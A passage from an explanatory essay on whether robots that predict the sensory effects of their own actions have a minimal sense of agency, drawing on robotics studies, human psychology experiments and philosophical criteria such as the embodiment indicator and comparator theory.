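The researchers relate this to object permanence, an infant's understanding that hidden things continue to exist. The software fills in the area behind the arm with old pixels, so if someone removed the ball while the arm covered it, the picture would still show the ball until the arm moved away.

### Ego-Foresight

The Berlin network needed a plain background because it had to predict everything in view. *Ego-Foresight* (Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a network that separates the robot from its surroundings without anyone marking the robot in the images.

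The network compresses a few camera images into 2,048 numbers, using 32 of them for the robot and the rest for the scene. A second component uses those 32 numbers and the robot's planned actions to predict how the 32 numbers will change. The network then combines this prediction with the unchanged scene numbers to generate the future image. Because 32 numbers can hold little information, the network learns during training to use them for whatever it can predict best from the actions, which is mostly the robot's own body.

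In one simulated task, the network predicted the movement of the arm but showed the door that the arm was opening in its original position. In another, it predicted the movement of a hammer once the robot had picked it up. Serra Nunes and colleagues describe the hammer as becoming part of the robot's body. But the robot moves both the door and the hammer, so the network apparently separates things by how closely they follow the commands, not by whether the robot caused their motion. On videos of a real arm pushing objects around a table, it likewise showed objects that moved in their original positions, although it often blurred those that the arm was about to push.

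Ego-Foresight was meant to speed up reinforcement learning, in which software learns a task by trial and reward and can need a very large number of attempts. Adding it to an existing learning method improved results on 17 of 25 simulated tasks, with larger gains on tasks that needed tools. It did not help on a set of tasks with distracting backgrounds, perhaps because the network still had to reproduce every pixel. Like the Berlin robots, the simulated robots began with motor babbling, which lasted 25,000 steps, because robots trained on rewards from the start did not vary their movements enough.

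Ego-Foresight receives commanded actions, such as joint torques, so its input is an efference copy in the strict sense. However, it compares predicted and real pictures only to train the network. The trained robot has no comparator and acts on the condensed list of numbers without checking any prediction.

### Which body is mine?

A robot that works among others may need to recognise itself in an image. Serra Nunes and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Lanillos, Pagès and Cheng in which a robot learned how its view should change as it moved in front of a mirror or a twin robot, and then classified whether it was looking at itself.

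In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Unitree G1 could tell its own body from a person's. A fixed camera about two metres away filmed the two together. Standard software cut out both bodies, and a neural network had to choose the robot's, using only the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faced.

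The network was trained without labels for the correct choice. During training, it compared the joint angles at one moment with the bodies filmed at that moment and at other times. If the joint angles show a raised left arm, one of the two bodies in the current picture must have its left arm raised, while most pictures from other times will show no such body. The network learned to score the current picture higher than the others, and it could do so reliably only by attending to the body whose shape changed with the joint angles.

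The system chose correctly in 99.69% of the test pictures with a person. In simulated scenes with two identical robots, where appearance gives no clue, it was right 99.50% of the time. General-purpose models given the picture and the joint angles did far worse. GPT-5.5 scored 43% with a person and 62% with a second robot, while guessing between two candidates gives 50%.

The researchers created the two-robot scenes by pairing separate simulated recordings at random, so the robots' poses were unrelated. The software also discards each body's position and size in the image, so it could not distinguish two G1s doing the same exercise in step and facing the same way.

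The researchers then used the selected outlines to train a model of the space the robot's body fills in each pose. Using this model, the real robot brought its hand within 10 centimetres of a target in 44 of 50 attempts. The model depended heavily on identifying the right body first. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in half of the training images, the overlap between the predicted and true body shapes fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

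*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) gave a robot's sensor data to a general-purpose model and asked it, in effect, what kind of machine it was part of. Without the camera, the model's score for identifying itself dropped to 1.66 out of 5, and it often described a robot on the ground as an inspection drone. Removing any other single sensor made little difference.

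### Fingers that touch each other

A robot hand that pinches a small object also presses its fingers against each other, and its touch sensors register both contacts. Ponnivalavan, Funabashi and colleagues (2026), in *TaSA*, trained a network to predict the readings caused by the fingers touching each other. They trained it on a little over two hours of the thumb and index finger moving against each other without any object, from light grazing to firm contact. The network learned to predict 180 force readings at the two fingertips from the joint positions and the commanded positions.

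The researchers then froze this network and gave its predictions, along with the raw touch readings, to a second network that controlled the hand. The second network has to learn how to use the difference between them, because the software does not subtract one from the other. The hand succeeded significantly more often than with raw touch readings alone at each of three tasks: inserting a lead into a mechanical pencil, pushing coins into a slot and fixing a paper clip to a sheet of paper. This supports using predicted self-touch, although the predictions also contain information about commanded positions, which the comparison network lacked.

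### Using an action without recording it

In the experiments so far, a person reads the prediction error or decides what it means. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) tests whether a network that predicts the effects of its own actions also keeps a record that it acted. In a simulation with no robot, a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, predicts a four-channel signal, and its own action is added to one of the channels.

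Ye measures "agency gain" as a difference between two squared prediction errors:

agency gain = error without knowledge of the action − error with knowledge of the action

Suppose the action adds 2 to the signal. A predictor without information about the action is off by 2, for a squared error of 4. If a predictor with that information is off by 0.5, its squared error is 0.25, so the gain is 3.75.

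The network could compensate for its actions in its predictions, but Ye often could not tell from its internal state that it had just acted. In the 50 steps after an action stopped, a simple classifier given this state detected the recent action in only 12.3% of cases, even though Ye had trained the network to store this information. Ye calls this the encoding gap and found that closing it required feedback about the network's own recent action. Ye makes no claims about consciousness.

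The same distinction applies to the whisker filter on SCRATCHbot, which subtracts the effect of each sweep without recording that the robot caused it.

### How this differs from ordinary noise removal

Much of the method is the same as in earlier sections. Ince's ASIMO also moved about while the software recorded its noise, and SCRATCHbot's filter also learned from the robot's own movements. A plain blue screen for the camera, like a quiet room for the microphones, ensures that the training data contain only the robot. The Berlin experiments are most distinctive in that the software has to learn the effects of movement from the robot's babbling, whereas the collision detectors on industrial arms need the arm's inertia and dimensions in advance.

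Schillaci, Lang and their colleagues use the size of the prediction error to label an event as caused by the robot or by something else. A noise remover, by contrast, passes the remainder to a speech recogniser as the cleaned signal, whatever its size.

| System | What the prediction uses | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ince's noise templates | Measured joint movement | Goes to the speech recogniser as cleaned sound |
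| Collision detector on an arm | Motor torque and measured movement | Triggers an alarm above a threshold |
| Schillaci's ego-noise model | Joint and motor data | Separates own from external sound |
| Lang's image network | Joint angles and their changes | Separates own from other movement |
| Ego-Foresight | Commanded actions | Trains the network |

The collision detector is the closest to the agency experiments because it also turns a residual into a label, "contact" or "no contact". It goes further in that the arm stops when it detects contact, whereas Lang and colleagues calculated the errors from recordings and the robot did not use them.

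The researchers describe their results as groundwork. *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* proposes that, as a first approximation, a robot would have a stronger sense of agency and body ownership the more accurately it predicted the effects of its own actions. It also says that nobody is close to establishing whether robots can have experiences. The review *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, by Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, reports an emerging view that networks of predictive models can generate key phenomena of the self in robots. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) says more cautiously that cancelling self-generated input "may contribute" to agency and the sense of control.

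### When somebody else moves the arm

In the training data for Lang's network, four of the inputs are the changes in joint angle between one picture and the next, although the published diagram labels them as motor commands. If the angles come from the joint sensors, a person could switch off the motors, reach in from outside the camera's view and swing the arm, and the inputs would be the same as when the robot moves itself. The network would predict the picture correctly, so the error would stay low and the software would count the movement as the robot's own.

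Chen's network would also choose the same body whether or not the motors were on. It correctly identifies which body belongs to the robot but not what moved that body, so in Gallagher's terms it is a test of ownership rather than agency.

Ego-Foresight would respond differently. With no commands going out, it would predict that the arm stays still, and the next picture would show that the arm had moved. The difference would be evidence that something else moved the arm, but the software does not currently calculate it while the robot is running. Pico's wheeled robot already makes such a comparison, so if its forward model used the commands, the rumble of its wheels would cause a prediction error when someone pushed it.

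## Criteria based on predicting one's own sensory effects

Researchers have proposed functional criteria for a minimal self or sense of agency. Ordinary robot software has the best chance of meeting those that concern how a system's own actions affect its sensors. Psychologists proposed one such criterion to explain how people recognise their own movements, consciousness researchers proposed another to assess AI systems, and a third comes from the study of early animals. The collision detector on a robot arm, Ince's noise templates, visual odometry and gaze stabilization are good test cases because engineers built them to solve practical problems.

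### When a sensation matches the prediction

The comparator theory gives the simplest criterion for a sense of agency. A system meets it if it predicts the sensory result of its own motor command, compares the prediction with the actual signal, and labels the signal as self-caused if they match. The argument for calling this a sense of agency has five steps.

1. A system that sends a motor command can use a copy of it to predict what its sensors will register.
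2. If the command is the only cause of the signal, the prediction and the signal match. If something else contributes, they differ.
3. A match is therefore evidence that the system caused the signal, and a mismatch is evidence that something else was involved.
4. A system that sorts its signals by this evidence distinguishes what it does from what happens to it.
5. Drawing this distinction is the job of the sense of agency, whatever having one feels like.

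Step 2 assumes an accurate prediction, which the robot with the worn neck did not have. Step 3 needs a qualification because a robot standing still in an empty room predicts no change and registers none, which is a perfect match although the robot has done nothing. The criterion therefore has to require a command as well as a match. Step 5 is a claim about people, which psychologists can test.

### Touch that people cause themselves

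Most people cannot tickle themselves. In the late 1990s Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith explained this with a comparator model, in which the brain predicts the touch from a copy of the motor command and weakens any sensation that matches the prediction. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, tested whether the brain can learn a new prediction.

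Thirty people tapped a sensor with the right index finger, and a device then tapped their left index finger with a force of 2 newtons. A second tap of varying force followed, and they judged which of the two was stronger. When the device responded at once, its tap felt about 0.14 newtons weaker than when the right hand was resting, but when it responded 100 milliseconds late, the tap felt no weaker. After 500 taps with that delay, the delayed tap felt weaker than before and the immediate one felt stronger. In another experiment, people who had become used to a delay of 150 milliseconds were less likely to find the delayed touch the more ticklish one.

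These results support the first two steps of the argument for human touch. They also show that the brain, much like the whisker filter, learns to discount whatever reliably follows the command. If another person had delivered every tap with the same timing, the brain would presumably have learned to discount those taps too.

### Ratings of control

How strong a touch feels is only indirect evidence about agency. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022) asked people about agency directly. Participants moved a hidden index finger while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either immediately or after 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds, and then rated their agency over the virtual hand from 1 to 6. For 37 of the 40 people in the main analysis, ratings fell as the delay grew. As the delay rose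 from 0 to 200 milliseconds, ratings fell by about 2 points when the scene was bright and by about 1.2 when it was dim.

A model that contained no estimate of visual noise explained the ratings best, which suggests that the less extreme ratings in the dim scene did not come from people allowing for how poorly they could see. A rating of agency therefore seems to be a fairly direct measure of the mismatch, about as simple as the threshold test in a collision detector.

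The participants moved in every trial, so the experiment shows that a mismatch weakens the sense of agency, but not that a match is enough to produce one.

Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, studied the steps between an action and its final result. Their participants wore a glove that controlled a robot hand, which lay in view above their own hidden hand. They learned that two keys produced different tones. Later, the robot hand sometimes moved the wrong finger, and the key sometimes produced the wrong tone. The participants estimated the time between the keypress and the tone, which people tend to judge as shorter when they act intentionally. Many psychologists use this effect, called intentional binding, as an indirect measure of agency.

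When the robot hand moved the correct finger, 16 participants estimated the interval at 397 milliseconds on average for the expected tone and 444 milliseconds for the unexpected one. When it moved the wrong finger, whether the tone was expected made no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 15 people, which also included a measurement of the N1, a brain response about 100 milliseconds after a sound. The N1 was smaller for expected tones, but only when the robot hand had moved the correct finger.

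Caspar and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency depends on tracking each step from the action to its result. If so, a single check at the end is not enough. The collision detector, which updates its residual throughout a movement, comes closer to such tracking than a Mars rover's slip check, which runs only occasionally.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Caspar and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt in control, and researchers dispute how closely intentional binding is related to such judgements. The N1 may also shrink for sounds that people did not cause.

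*I, You, Robot* (Egan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) measured the N1 in 40 people who listened to tones while watching a hand press a button on a screen. The hand was a human hand, a robot hand they believed a person controlled, or a robot hand they believed a computer controlled. Compared with tones at unpredictable moments, the N1 was smaller for the human hand and for the robot hand believed to be controlled by a person. A later response, the P2, was smaller for all three hands. The N1 did not differ significantly among the three hands, so it remains unclear whether human control matters. The participants had not pressed anything themselves, so a smaller response does not show that the brain has marked a sound as its own.

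Egan and colleagues also cite experiments in which a tone's predictability alone reduced the N1. SCRATCHbot's filter on the whisker's own readings similarly cancels any regular signal, whether or not the robot causes it.

### An illusion that did not appear

If a match is enough to produce a sense of agency, researchers should be able to create a false one by having a machine make a movement that a person has prepared, at the right moment. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, tried this in two experiments.

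In one experiment, nine people rested a hand in a device that could lift their fingers. A green light told them to lift the index finger, and a yellow light, shown in about a fifth of the trials, told them to keep it still. In half of the trials, the device lifted the finger at about the time they would have lifted it themselves. Electrodes recorded their muscle activity, and the participants then reported whether they had moved the finger. Christensen and Grünbaum expected people to be so ready to move that they would sometimes claim the device's movement as their own.

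In 3,600 trials, people claimed only 13 times to have moved a finger when there was no muscle activity, mostly in trials where the device had not lifted that finger. They denied movements they had made 104 times, although one person accounted for 59 of these.

In the other experiment, 14 people prepared to lift a thumb, an index finger or both, and a second signal sometimes told them to make a different movement. The device then lifted the finger they had prepared to move. They almost never mistook this movement for their own.

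Christensen and Grünbaum think the sense of agency over a movement may come from the motor signal itself, without any comparison. This would explain why their participants, who had sent no command for the device's movement, were so hard to fool. But the experiments were small, and the device's timing was imprecise. In the second experiment it always acted 250 milliseconds after the signal, while people's reaction times vary. Kilteni's results show that a mismatch of 100 milliseconds matters, so the participants' comparators may have correctly detected one. The missing illusion is a problem for the comparator theory but does not refute it.

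Christensen and Grünbaum also make two theoretical objections. First, the theory uses the same mechanism to explain reduced sensation and the sense of agency, although a better match should weaken the sensation and strengthen the sense of agency. An additional step would have to invert the signal, and nobody has proposed one. For a robot this step is trivial, because software can check whether a residual is small. Second, a motor command may be enough to predict how an arm will feel when it moves, but predicting when a car engine will start after someone turns the key takes knowledge of engines. The theory is therefore more plausible for a person's own movements than for events further away.

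If the motor signal alone produces the sense of agency, the functional criterion is even easier to meet, since a robot would only have to register that it had sent a command. But even this isn't automatic. Ye's simulated network used its actions in its predictions, yet its internal state usually kept no detectable record of them.

### What robots do with a match

The table applies the comparator criterion to the four test cases. For gaze stabilization it uses ARMAR-III, which compares predicted with actual sensor readings.

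| System | Does the prediction use a command? | What happens with a mismatch | What happens with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detector | Partly, through the motor torque | Raises an alarm | Nothing |
| Ince's noise templates | No, it uses measured joint movement | Goes to the speech recogniser | The software removes the sound |
| Visual odometry | Usually not | Corrects the estimated movement | The estimate stays the same |
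| Gaze stabilization on ARMAR-III | No, it uses joint encoders | Moves the eyes | The reflexes stay idle |

None of these systems labels a sensation as caused by the robot when it matches the prediction. Lang's software for the NAO humanoid does classify movements as the robot's own or not, but it relies on changes in the joint angles.

Engineers could easily add the missing step to a system that uses commands:

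own = a command went out, and |residual| < threshold

With a threshold of 1 pixel, the software gives the correct answer in three cases involving the turning head from the first section. If the neck motor turns the head, the prediction is −10 pixels, the wall slides by −10 pixels, and the software marks the slide as self-caused. If a hand turns the head, there is no command, so the software doesn't mark the slide as self-caused. If the neck jams, the residual is +10 pixels, and the software again marks nothing as self-caused.

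The rule does worse with mixed causes. The coat of the person walking past slides by −13 pixels, which leaves a residual of −3, so the software does not mark the slide as its own even though the robot caused 10 of the 13 pixels. The software would have to separate the robot's part of the signal from the rest, as a noise remover already does.

Engineers usually discard the part of a sensory signal that matches the prediction, but it can be informative. According to Christensen and Grünbaum, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay objected to the idea of cancellation as early as 1966. When people run a finger over an even surface, the sensation matches the prediction, yet they still feel a stationary surface. MacKay concluded that the brain treats the match as evidence that the world is stable. Visual odometry similarly treats features as stationary when their motion fits the camera's movement.

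### The embodiment indicator

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They regard AI systems with more of these indicators as better candidates for consciousness, and concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate. A system meets their embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs change its inputs, including "some systematic effects", and uses this model in perception or control. This is close to a description of a forward model.

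Their reasoning draws on the philosopher Susan Hurley, who argued that consciousness requires a perspective. In Hurley's account, a creature has a perspective only if what it perceives depends systematically on what it does and it keeps track of this dependence. Butlin and colleagues explain that the sensory input of a body that moves around can change because the world changes, because the body moves itself, or because something else moves it. To tell these cases apart, it has to keep track of its own active movements and learn how they affect its senses. It can then also recognise being moved, when its senses register the changes typical of movement but it has sent no command. This makes passing the pushed-robot test part of having a perspective.

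Butlin and colleagues do not require a physical body, so a system that controls a simulated one can qualify. But a model that predicts the effects of actions is not enough if it is used only for planning. The Go program AlphaGo predicted the consequences of its moves, but its opponent's moves also affected every position it received, whereas turning one's head has a direct and systematic effect on what one sees. Butlin and colleagues name two uses of a model that are typical of a body: separating self-caused from outside changes, and controlling limbs when sensory feedback arrives late.

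They found few AI systems that used a model in either way. Some networks predicted how a robot's actions would change its camera view, but were not designed to interpret changes that the actions could not explain. Some drones and other robots used learned models, but it was unclear whether the models were used for control or only for planning. Their best example was a 2021 system by Friedrich and colleagues that combined a forward model's predictions with delayed sensor readings to control simple simulated limbs.

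PaLM-E, a language model that planned actions for a robot, did not fit these criteria well. Both its main parts had learned by imitating people, so they had no opportunity to learn how their own outputs affected their inputs.

### Did field robots already meet it?

SCRATCHbot met the indicator, taken literally, in 2010. Its learned filter separated changes the robot caused from changes with outside causes, which is the use in perception that Butlin and colleagues describe. They looked mainly at systems trained with machine learning, so their "few" does not describe robotics as a whole.

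The collision detector does best of the four test cases because it uses a model of how motor torque affects the arm and also registers a push.

Ince's templates relate measured movement to sound, so they model how the body affects the microphones but not how the robot's outputs do. Nishimura's gesture templates meet the literal wording of the criterion, since the motion command selects the expected noise.

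Visual odometry uses an exact model of how camera movement changes the image, but it usually does not distinguish between a robot moving itself and being pushed. HDVIO2.0 does, because it takes the drone's thrust into account.

The command version of the iCub's gaze stabilization meets the indicator, but the gyroscope version does not, because it needs no model of the robot's outputs.

### Does the model have to be learned?

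The definition of the embodiment indicator does not mention learning, but Butlin and colleagues discuss it throughout their argument, and in their case studies they ask whether a system could have learned a model of its own effects. If learning is required, SCRATCHbot still passes, as would Zhu's detector, which learned its model. The standard collision detector would fail because engineers wrote its model by hand.

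The best argument for requiring learning comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Butlin and colleagues cite on agency in general. Dretske holds that a system's output is an action only if the system produces it because of its own sensitivity to the output's benefits. On this view, a thermostat's response to cold is not an action, because the thermostat responds that way only because its designer made it do so.

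But strictly requiring a system to have learned its own model has an odd consequence. Suppose one robot learns a model of its whiskers and engineers copy the finished software to another. If neither learns any more, the two robots perform the same computations and tell touch from swinging equally well, yet only the first would meet the criterion. Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, assuming that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. On that view, a model's history should not matter in itself. A system that keeps learning does differ in what it computes, because it can adjust when a whisker bends or a motor wears out.

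### From consciousness to agency

Butlin and colleagues proposed embodiment as an indicator of consciousness. Using it as a criterion for a sense of agency requires the further assumption that the ability to separate self-caused from outside changes, which contributes to a perspective, is also the main part of a sense of agency. This is reasonable because the comparator theory relies on the same ability. But the assumption leaves out goals, which Butlin and colleagues cover in a separate indicator. A robot could identify exactly which changes it had caused without having aimed at any of them.

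A functional criterion for agency does not depend on computational functionalism. Someone who thinks that no computer could be conscious can still agree that a robot distinguishes driving from being pushed.

Butlin and colleagues claim only that the indicator makes a system a better candidate for consciousness, not that it is necessary or sufficient. Treating it as sufficient for a minimal sense of agency is therefore a stronger claim than theirs.

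### A self that begins with feedback

Jékely and colleagues start from the earliest animals and propose a minimal self, the body-self, that requires even less than a forward model. An animal has a body-self if its actions affect its own senses and this feedback, together with the shape of its body, lets it sense and act as a single unit. The animal does not need to keep track of its own commands.

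Sponges, which have no nervous system, have only a partial body-self. They pump water through their bodies to feed, and cells near the outlet probably sense the flow. When waste clogs the canals and the flow drops, the sponge contracts and expels the waste. Sponges respond to the effects of their own pumping without comparing them with a copy of any command.

The shape of an animal's body can also replace a calculation. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has some of its flow sensors at the tip of its head, where the water stands still relative to the larva as it swims. Its swimming should therefore hardly affect these sensors, so they can detect other currents. An engineer does something similar by mounting a microphone where the robot's fan does not blow on it.

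Jékely and colleagues think that copies of commands came later, perhaps when animals had a larger range of movements. An animal that always swims the same way can rely on a fixed correction, but one that moves in many ways needs to register which movement it is making. Robots have the same problem with motor noise. A copy of the command is not enough by itself, though. Zebrafish keep gliding after they stop beating their tails, and the signal that suppresses their flow sensors can continue during the glide, so it must reflect the lasting effect of the movement.

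An animal with such a mechanism actively distinguishes self from other, which Jékely and colleagues describe as a self "in a richer sense". They do not apply these ideas to robots, but the two levels give different results for the test cases. Three of the four have the feedback that a body-self needs. Moving the eyes changes the image that controls the next eye movement, a rover's driving changes the pictures that determine its next drive, and an arm's movement can cause a contact that stops it. Ince's templates lack this feedback, because the software removes the motor noise without using it to guide the robot's movements. The richer self requires tracking the particular action under way, so the collision detector and the iCub's command version come closest.

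Neither level implies that an animal or a robot feels anything. Vallortigara objects that such accounts do not explain how feedback or an efference copy could give rise to feeling, and he thinks only the more advanced mechanism could be connected with consciousness. His own hypothesis almost reverses the comparator theory, because cancelling self-generated signals would remove a feeling rather than create one. He suggests that a touch produces a small bodily reaction with its own efference copy, and that active movement cancels this copy. Someone who reaches out and touches an object would therefore mainly perceive the object, while someone hit by the object would feel the touch as their own.

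### The speakerphone objection

A speakerphone that cancels its own echo meets most of these criteria. Like a talking robot's echo canceller, it predicts the echo from a copy of its own output, and it passes its version of the pushed-robot test. It satisfies the literal wording of the embodiment indicator, and one more line of code would make it satisfy the comparator criterion. If these criteria are sufficient for a minimal sense of agency, a speakerphone has one, which most people would see as a reason to reject the criteria.

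One possible reply is to accept that a speakerphone has a minimal sense of agency. Jékely and colleagues treat even the body-self as a matter of degree. A speakerphone does distinguish its own output from other sounds, and calling this the simplest form of a sense of agency doesn't imply that it feels anything. On this reading, though, "minimal sense of agency" means little more than "efference copy with a comparator", and saying that robots have one adds nothing to a description of their software.

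The reply also leaves out the fact that a speakerphone doesn't decide what to play, since the sound comes from the person at the other end of the line. Gallagher defines the sense of agency as the sense of generating an action, and the speakerphone only passes one on. A robot that composes its own sentences could use the same echo canceller, so the relevant difference between the two lies outside the canceller.

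Another reply is to treat the criteria as one sign among several, as Butlin and colleagues do with their indicators in their original work and its 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, note that both works depend on assumptions that not everybody accepts, such as computational functionalism. Their own method combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in different theories, and they check that it gives plausible results for a human and a thermostat.

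Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a speakerphone feels anything, and that echo cancellation is twice as common in things that feel as in things that don't. Learning that the speakerphone cancels its echo raises the chance to only about 2 in 1,000.

The numbers are hard to choose. For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues get results from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. This reply also has a more basic problem when applied to agency. Weighing signs makes sense for something hidden, such as consciousness, but an engineer can check whether a robot's software separates its own effects from outside ones by reading the code or pushing the robot. Treating the criteria as signs therefore changes the question from what the robot does to what it might feel.

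The remaining reply is to add conditions. Butlin and colleagues did this with a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Because that definition includes thermostats, they also required that an agent's outputs affect its later inputs, that it pursue goals, and that it learn which outputs help it reach them. A speakerphone meets the first condition, because its sound returns to the microphone. But it does not choose its sounds to achieve anything, and it learns only to predict an echo.

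These conditions exclude some robots as well as speakerphones. The standard collision detector belongs to an arm that follows a programmed path, and the Mars rovers' software did not learn how to drive. The network that steadies the G1's hand did learn from rewards to pursue a goal, but nobody has shown that it contains a model of what its commands do. Butlin and colleagues point out that success at a task does not prove that a network has such a model, because it can learn to control a body without one. Ego-Foresight has such a model and learns from rewards, but it has no comparator once it is trained. So most of the systems that clearly separate their own effects from outside ones have not learned to pursue goals.

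## Criteria that ask for more than a match

Conditions about goals and learning exclude speakerphones, but they leave open whether comparing a prediction with a sensation can produce a sense of agency, as the comparator theory expects. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue that even a perfect match can never do so by itself. They accept that the theorists behind the comparator model may have had further processes in mind, but they object to drawing conclusions about agency from experiments and robots that test only for a match. One of their examples is a robot head from 2009 that learned how its movements related to what it saw, which its makers considered a basic form of self-awareness.

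They trace the mistake to research on adults. An adult who moves a delayed cursor and reports less control already understands what it means to cause something, so the experimenter only has to find out when the sense of agency appears. Infants and robots may lack that understanding. Three-month-old babies look differently at a live picture of their own legs than at a distorted one, so they notice whether the picture follows their movements, but they may not know that they are the ones moving.

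### The argument against sufficiency

1. A sense of agency has at least the content "my action caused this event".
2. That content includes an action the system represents as its own, an event, and a causal relation between them. In the notation of logic, the system has to represent mine(a) and cause(a, e).
3. A match represents only that two things are equal: equal(prediction, observation).
4. An equality contains nothing about ownership or causes.
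5. Some other process therefore has to supply them, so a match is not sufficient for a sense of agency.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues leave feeling aside and assume only that anything with a sense of agency has at least the content in step 1. They add that step 3 may credit a comparator with too much, because it could send signals down two different paths without even representing the equality.

Suppose a robot has learned that the corridor lights come on at six. At six its prediction matches what it sees, but it did not switch the lights on. The rule in the previous section avoids treating the lights as the robot's own doing by also requiring a command. But if the robot happens to raise its arm at six every evening, it has issued a command and its prediction comes true, so under this rule the lights count as its own doing.

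### Three readings of the ego-noise robot

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues see three ways that Schillaci's robot, which predicted its own motor noise, could know that it had made the noise.

1. **The robot doesn't know.** It sorts sounds into two groups, and the researchers interpret the groups as "self" and "other".
2. **The researchers wrote in the labels.** The robot sorts the sounds in the same way and attaches a label that somebody chose in advance.
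3. **The robot infers the cause.** It works out from the match that its own earlier action produced the sound, and that it is a distinct thing in the world.

An example borrowed from the psychologist Jean Mandler illustrates mere sorting. A factory machine can drop nuts into one bin and bolts into another without having any concept of a nut. Labels in the code add little, since swapping the words "self" and "other" would change only the printout. Only a robot that infers the cause of a sound could have a sense of agency, and the inference, not the match, would produce it. The published robot sorts sounds by the size of an error, which is consistent with sorting alone or sorting with labels, neither of which involves an inference.

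Research on infants offers a way to tell sorting from inference by behaviour. In one experiment, a ribbon ties a baby's leg to a mobile, and the baby kicks more once kicking moves it. Some psychologists took this as evidence that the baby understands the cause, but in computer simulations by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, a simpler mechanism produced the same increase. The baby's reaction when the ribbon is untied is more informative, because a baby who expects the kick to work should be surprised. In a study of babies aged 3 to 4.5 months, the group whose brain signals showed such surprise also kicked even more for a while, then less.

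The same test works on a talking robot with an unplugged loudspeaker. Its echo canceller only adapts to the missing echo. If the robot repeated a word to check whether the loudspeaker still worked, it would be treating its own speech as a cause.

### An arm, a rover and a filter

A robot would need more than a comparator to infer causes. According to Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, it would need a model of its environment and of itself, a way to represent the event and the match in a form it can reason with, and the ability to reason about causes. Three ordinary systems each meet some of these requirements.

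The first is the industrial arm that stops on contact. The second is a Mars rover that halts when it slips. The third is a Kalman filter, which predicts a robot's next state from the present one. Its prediction step is

predicted state = A × old state + B × u

where A describes how the state changes by itself, u is the control input and B is the effect of that input. Suppose a robot is at 2 metres and receives a command to drive half a metre. With A and B both 1, the filter predicts 2.5 metres. If the camera images put the robot at 2.1, the filter moves its estimate towards 2.1 and carries on.

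| System | Model of itself | Model of its surroundings | What the software does with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that stops on contact | Detailed: masses, lengths and motor torques | One outside torque per joint | Labels it "contact", names the link and stops |
| Rover that halts on slip | The distance its wheels should cover | Landmarks that it assumes are still | Stops and leaves the next step to people |
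| Filter with a control input | The effect of each command | Usually none beyond random disturbance | Corrects the estimate |

The arm has the best model of itself, and its software reports the result in a form that a reasoning program could use, such as "contact at link 4". But engineers decided in advance that a large residual means contact, and the software attaches the labels they wrote to its readings. As the test with the unannounced weight showed, it cannot take into account that the arm might be carrying something.

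People do the causal reasoning for the rover, as they did when a stone stalled Spirit's wheel. The filter leaves the least evidence for such reasoning, because it absorbs the mismatch into its next estimate. Newer systems that use residuals also stop before inferring a cause. Zhu's 2026 contact detector raises an alarm, and HDVIO2.0 (2025) estimates a force.

It is fairly clear how an engineer could add the missing step. The residual would go to a planner that stores several possible explanations and the sensor readings expected under each. If a rover has stopped making progress, for example, its wheels should turn freely in loose sand, one wheel should stall if a stone is wedged against it, and a dead motor should draw no current. The planner could compare these predictions with the actual readings, then command a small movement to decide between the remaining explanations.

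A language model could write the explanation in plain words, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model used the residual. An engineer could test this by giving the model a false residual. If the explanation stayed the same, the model probably based it on the situation instead.

### Is a forward model already a causal model?

The strongest reply to Zaadnoordijk and colleagues is that the causal content lies in the prediction, while they look for it in the match. A forward model predicts what will happen if the robot issues a certain command, and that prediction is a claim about cause and effect.

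*Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge, which help to judge this reply. Association is knowing which things occur together, intervention is knowing what would happen if one did something, and counterfactual knowledge is knowing what would have happened if one had acted differently.

Whether a forward model can reach the level of intervention depends on how it learned. Suppose a rover's drivers command 5 centimetres per second on sand, where slip halves the speed, and 10 on rock, where nothing is lost. The rover moves at 2.5 and 10. A model that fits a straight line to these numbers predicts 1.5 centimetres per second of extra movement for each extra centimetre per second of command. The true figure is 0.5 on sand and 1 on rock. If the drivers now command 10 on sand, the model predicts 10 but the rover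 moves at 5. The fitted line mixes the effect of the command with the drivers' habit of commanding higher speeds on rock.

Motor babbling avoids this, because random commands are unrelated to the ground. It also solves the problem of the corridor lights, because when a robot raises its arm at random times, the lights don't follow its movements.

With an exact model, the subtraction reaches the counterfactual level. In the example of the turning head, the walker's coat slid by −13 pixels, and the residual of −3 is how far it would have slid if the head had not turned. Every noise remover that works from commands similarly estimates, at each moment, what the sensor would have registered without the command.

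The reply is good up to a point, but one of its limits is that the subtraction assumes the outside world would have behaved the same way without the robot's action. Suppose the person was standing still and stepped left only because the robot's head turned towards them. The residual is still −3, so the software treats the step as an outside event. But the person would not have moved if the head had not turned, so the residual should be 0. People's sense of agency often concerns effects of this kind, such as making someone turn round by calling their name.

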